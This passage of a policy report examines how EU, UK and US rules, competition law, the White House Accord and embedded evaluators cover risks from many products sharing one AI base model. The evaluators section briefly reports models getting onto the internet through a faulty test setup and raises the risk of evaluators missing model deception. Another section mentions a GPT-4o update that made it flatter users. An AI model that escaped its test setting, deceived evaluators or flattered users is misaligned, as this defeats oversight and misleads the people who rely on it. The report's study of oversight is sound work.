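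The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A widely shared model can fall below this threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, uses 32 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the threshold only after training on about 52 trillion tokens, and Moonshot has reported using roughly 30 trillion.

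The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, partly based on how many business users it has. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is the closest the Act comes to measuring dependence, but it has the same weakness as market share. A company that downloads Kimi's weights doesn't have to register with Moonshot, and a company that subscribes to Cursor registers with Cursor rather than with the developer of the underlying model.

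The documents for downstream companies should help them understand what the model can and can't do. The Act's list of minimum contents includes the model's intended tasks, its design and the kind of data it learned from. The list doesn't require suppliers to warn these companies about newly discovered flaws, although suppliers must keep the documents up to date. Suppliers of free open-source models are exempt from these duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

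Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a model supplier if its further training uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Cursor would probably exceed that threshold, since one of its employees said that only about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 came from Kimi and the rest from Cursor's own training. But Cursor's duties would cover only its own changes, so anyone who wanted to know what Composer 2 inherited from Kimi would still need Moonshot's documents.

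### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could stop every product that runs the model on its supplier's servers, but it wouldn't remove a flaw from copies that other companies had already fine-tuned. It would also affect customers much like an outage, so the Commission would have to weigh the flaw against the damage from withdrawing a model that thousands of products need.

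So far the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th.) Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

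Companies that build AI systems on a model can also complain to the Commission if they suspect its supplier has broken the rules. No one else can use this channel, and the general complaints tool excludes the duties of model suppliers, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. A software company that builds a medical assistant on Gemini could therefore complain about Google's documents, but a hospital that only bought the assistant would have to persuade the software company to complain.

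The office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, though a panel of 60 independent experts supports it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense for a small office, but it would leave out less capable models that many products share.

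### How financial regulators oversee shared suppliers

Financial regulators have more experience with shared suppliers, because many banks have long rented computers from the same few cloud companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial authorities designate a technology supplier as critical. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) lists the criteria, which include the supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in essential activities and whether customers have alternatives. These criteria are a much better guide than the AI Act's computing threshold to how many organisations would be in trouble if one supplier failed.

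A lead overseer can then demand information from the supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. The supplier can be fined for refusing to cooperate with an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. If it rejects one, national regulators can, as a last resort, tell banks to suspend their use of the service.

In November 2025, EU financial authorities designated 19 suppliers for oversight, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. As of early December 2026, none of the 19 is a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Marc Andries, who helps direct the oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to join the list "sooner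 rather than later".

The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November. No specialist AI developer is among the nine. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

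Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but both regimes list them as technology suppliers to finance, and the British one covers only the specific services the financial system depends on. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore has a supervised host, while a bank that buys the same model directly from Anthropic doesn't. In either case, no financial regulator supervises the company that trained the model.

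Both regimes also focus mainly on keeping services running. Designated suppliers in the UK must manage risks to their critical services and promptly tell regulators and customers about major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). The detailed rules also require suppliers to control changes to those services and map what the services depend on. Applied to an AI developer, these rules could help prevent an outage or a badly tested update, but they would do less about a model that runs reliably and gives every bank the same wrong estimate of a borrower's risk.

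Starting with service failures makes practical sense. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them began with a supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all incidents caused little or no disruption, but these figures might not include a wrong answer that every bank trusted.

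For now, European regulators influence AI developers mainly through the banks. In July 2026 the three authorities set out how banks should manage risks from the most advanced models. Their statement puts no new legal duties on developers, but banks must already include rights such as audits and incident notices in their supplier contracts, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains. A large bank may get a developer to agree to an inspection, but a small one has little bargaining power.

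### Warnings about shared models in finance

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. The Bank's 2024 survey with the Financial Conduct Authority found that the three most-used model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. But firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that suppliers had implemented for them as highly important, so this growing concentration didn't yet mean that a model's failure would stop a bank from operating.

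These figures also appear in the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The board coordinates financial regulators internationally but can't compel anyone to act. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that in August 2026 the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, told financial firms and technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

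The board's most detailed advice, though, is for individual banks. In October 2026 it published 12 recommended practices, on matters such as the role of a bank's directors and the choice of models (PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026)). In its comments on the draft, the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry group, had said that practices at individual institutions might not fully deal with concentration and correlated behaviour. The institute is right, because if 100 banks each follow the advice carefully and choose the best model, they may all choose the same one.

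### Competition law

Competition law deals with concentration directly, but it doesn't forbid a company from leading its market. The usual offences are excluding rivals unfairly and merging in ways that reduce competition. Even large investments in AI developers may fall outside the merger rules. In 2024 and 2025, the UK's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic didn't qualify for a merger investigation.

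In September 2025, a US court that had found Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search barred the company from exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app. The ban helps rival assistants get onto phones, but it doesn't stop Apple from choosing Google's models as a basis for Siri.

Stronger remedies might not produce different engines either. If a court split a leading AI company in two, both halves would probably keep copies of the same weights, with the same flaws. Making the company license its model to rivals would spread those flaws further. Competition authorities can do more for diversity by stopping a leader from buying a rival that trains its own base model. They can also challenge contracts that make it hard to switch suppliers, which would help customers during an outage or after a bad change in terms.

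Competition law can also obstruct cooperation on safety. If three leading AI companies agreed to delay their next models, a US court might treat this as an agreement to limit output, which is usually illegal whatever the companies' motives. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous might be making the same argument. A law that made every company wait, like the one Amodei wants, would avoid the problem because the companies would be following a legal rule rather than a private agreement.

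In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns, so companies could probably warn each other about a flaw like ShadowMQ. Sharing figures for spare computing capacity might help them absorb each other's customers in an outage, but it is riskier because competitors could use the same figures to coordinate prices.

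### The White House Accord

The United States has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the process and make sure problems get fixed. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other people's systems.

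On 3 December, the White House announced dates for these steps, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. The companies also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January.

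The accord creates no legal duties, though it says the measures might later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Public promises can still matter, since investors and customers will notice if a company has no auditor by January. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. If six auditors use six methods, it will be hard to tell whether two companies' models share a flaw. Customers don't receive the findings from any of the four layers either.

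The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Encouragement from officials doesn't exempt competitors from antitrust law, so they will need to be careful about what they agree on. They may be somewhat reassured that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, helps lead the government's new AI task force.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

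Two of the six companies had already given outsiders access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four assessors can examine more aspects of a model than one, but a problem might still fall outside all four scopes.

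Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, but regulators can order a bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds. Bank examiners' findings are usually confidential, but METR can tell everyone who depends on Claude about a flaw.

Because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it might recognise a flaw that Claude and GPT models share, which neither company could easily do alone. But confidentiality could prevent it from comparing the models in detail. A shared assessor can also cause the same failure at several companies, as Irregular did when its faulty test setup let several companies' models onto the internet. If METR's methods missed a certain kind of deception, models from both companies might pass its assessment with the same flaw.

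### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that lacks expertise may have to rely on the company it regulates. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes the concern that EU regulators depend so much on large technology companies' infrastructure and knowledge that the companies help decide how the rules work. American aviation used a similar arrangement for decades, with mostly good results.

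The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers check much of a new design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than anyone in government, and there are many more of them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff to do all the work itself. Flying had become extremely safe under this system.

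Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. An early design let the software move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, where a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Some FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the change and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

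In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld crucial information. Some Boeing employees did checks for the FAA. They were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. The committee cited a 2016 survey of these employees in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure.

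Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and even a regulator that does all its own checks can miss a change that a company hides. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS wasn't fixed. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

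Other countries' regulators had largely accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, so its mistake affected them too. After the second crash, many of them grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. A mistake in evaluating an AI system could spread the same way if several governments rely on one evaluator's report. Duplicating tests is expensive, but it gives a second regulator a chance to notice what the first one missed.

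Congress changed the rules in 2020 so that the FAA must approve the company employees who act for it, companies may not interfere with those employees' work, and manufacturers must disclose more safety information. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, an AI company hires its own auditor. AI models also change far more often than aircraft. An auditor who approved a version of Claude in January would need to know about any important change in February, just as the FAA needed to know that MCAS had become more powerful.

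### Which failures each tool reaches

Unlike the other tools, European data protection law deals directly with a supplier whose scores decide what happens to people at many companies. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that SCHUFA, a German firm that sells credit scores to lenders, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily. SCHUFA therefore couldn't avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying that lenders make the final choice, an argument similar to Workday's defence in the American hiring case. But each person has to challenge their own score, and the ruling doesn't require anyone to count how many people are rejected by every lender.

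The table shows what each tool could do about four kinds of failure.

| Tool | Flawed base model | Outage | Bad update | Uniform decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Can order changes or a recall, mainly for the gravest risks | Only if it causes serious harm | Updated documents and incident reports, mostly afterwards | Checks on each hiring or credit system from December 2027 |
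| DORA and the UK regime | Little | Strong for designated suppliers, but no specialist AI developer yet | Useful if it disrupts a designated service | None |
| Competition law | May preserve alternatives | May make switching easier | May make switching easier | May preserve alternatives |
| EU data protection law | None | None | None | Lets individuals challenge a decision or a shared score |
| White House Accord | Auditors might find it, but the promise is voluntary | None | Only if auditors check each version | None |
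| Assessors inside AI companies | Might find and publish it, within their agreed scope | Little | Might find it before release | Little |

Outside finance, these tools cover bad updates poorly. None of them generally requires an AI developer to release a model in stages or to warn customers before its behaviour changes. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users might break no rule until it had caused serious harm. Voluntary technical standards could fill part of this gap, but only if companies follow them.

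Uniform decisions are also a problem because the law mostly examines one system or one employer at a time. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, would test whether each system treats groups fairly but wouldn't show whether the same person is screened out by every employer, as some applicants were in the pymetrics data.

### Nobody may be counting

To oversee a shared supplier, an authority first has to know how many organisations depend on it. Financial regulators have made the most progress, but even they have little data. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none more often. Only a few collected data on whether AI was causing firms to act alike.

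The board suggested counting how many financial firms use each widely used pre-trained model. This is hard because some banks that modify a supplier's model report the result as the supplier's, while others report it as their own. Reports of the second kind leave out the base model, which an authority would need to know. Most surveys also cover only the banks, although suppliers may have better records of who uses their models.

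Suppose a regulator overcame these problems and found that 50 of 100 banks used model A, 30 used model B and 20 used model C. If the models failed independently, the 100 banks would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. If errors in different models had a correlation of 0.4, as Begin and colleagues found for small models, the figure would be about 1.6. The regulator could calculate the first figure from a survey, but for the second it would have to run the same realistic cases through all three models and compare their mistakes.

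Outages can provide evidence of dependence on a shared supplier with less effort. The Financial Stability Board cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and in how much prices moved. Regulators could record which banks' services slow or stop when an AI supplier fails. These records would reveal some dependence that the banks had missed, but only on suppliers that had failed.

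Outside finance, there may be no such count. The AI Office can demand information from model suppliers, so it could ask how many products use each model and which other models are derived from it. The business-user criterion in the AI Act gives it a reason to ask, but its first requests, as Mondaq and Mätzler describe them, concerned other matters.
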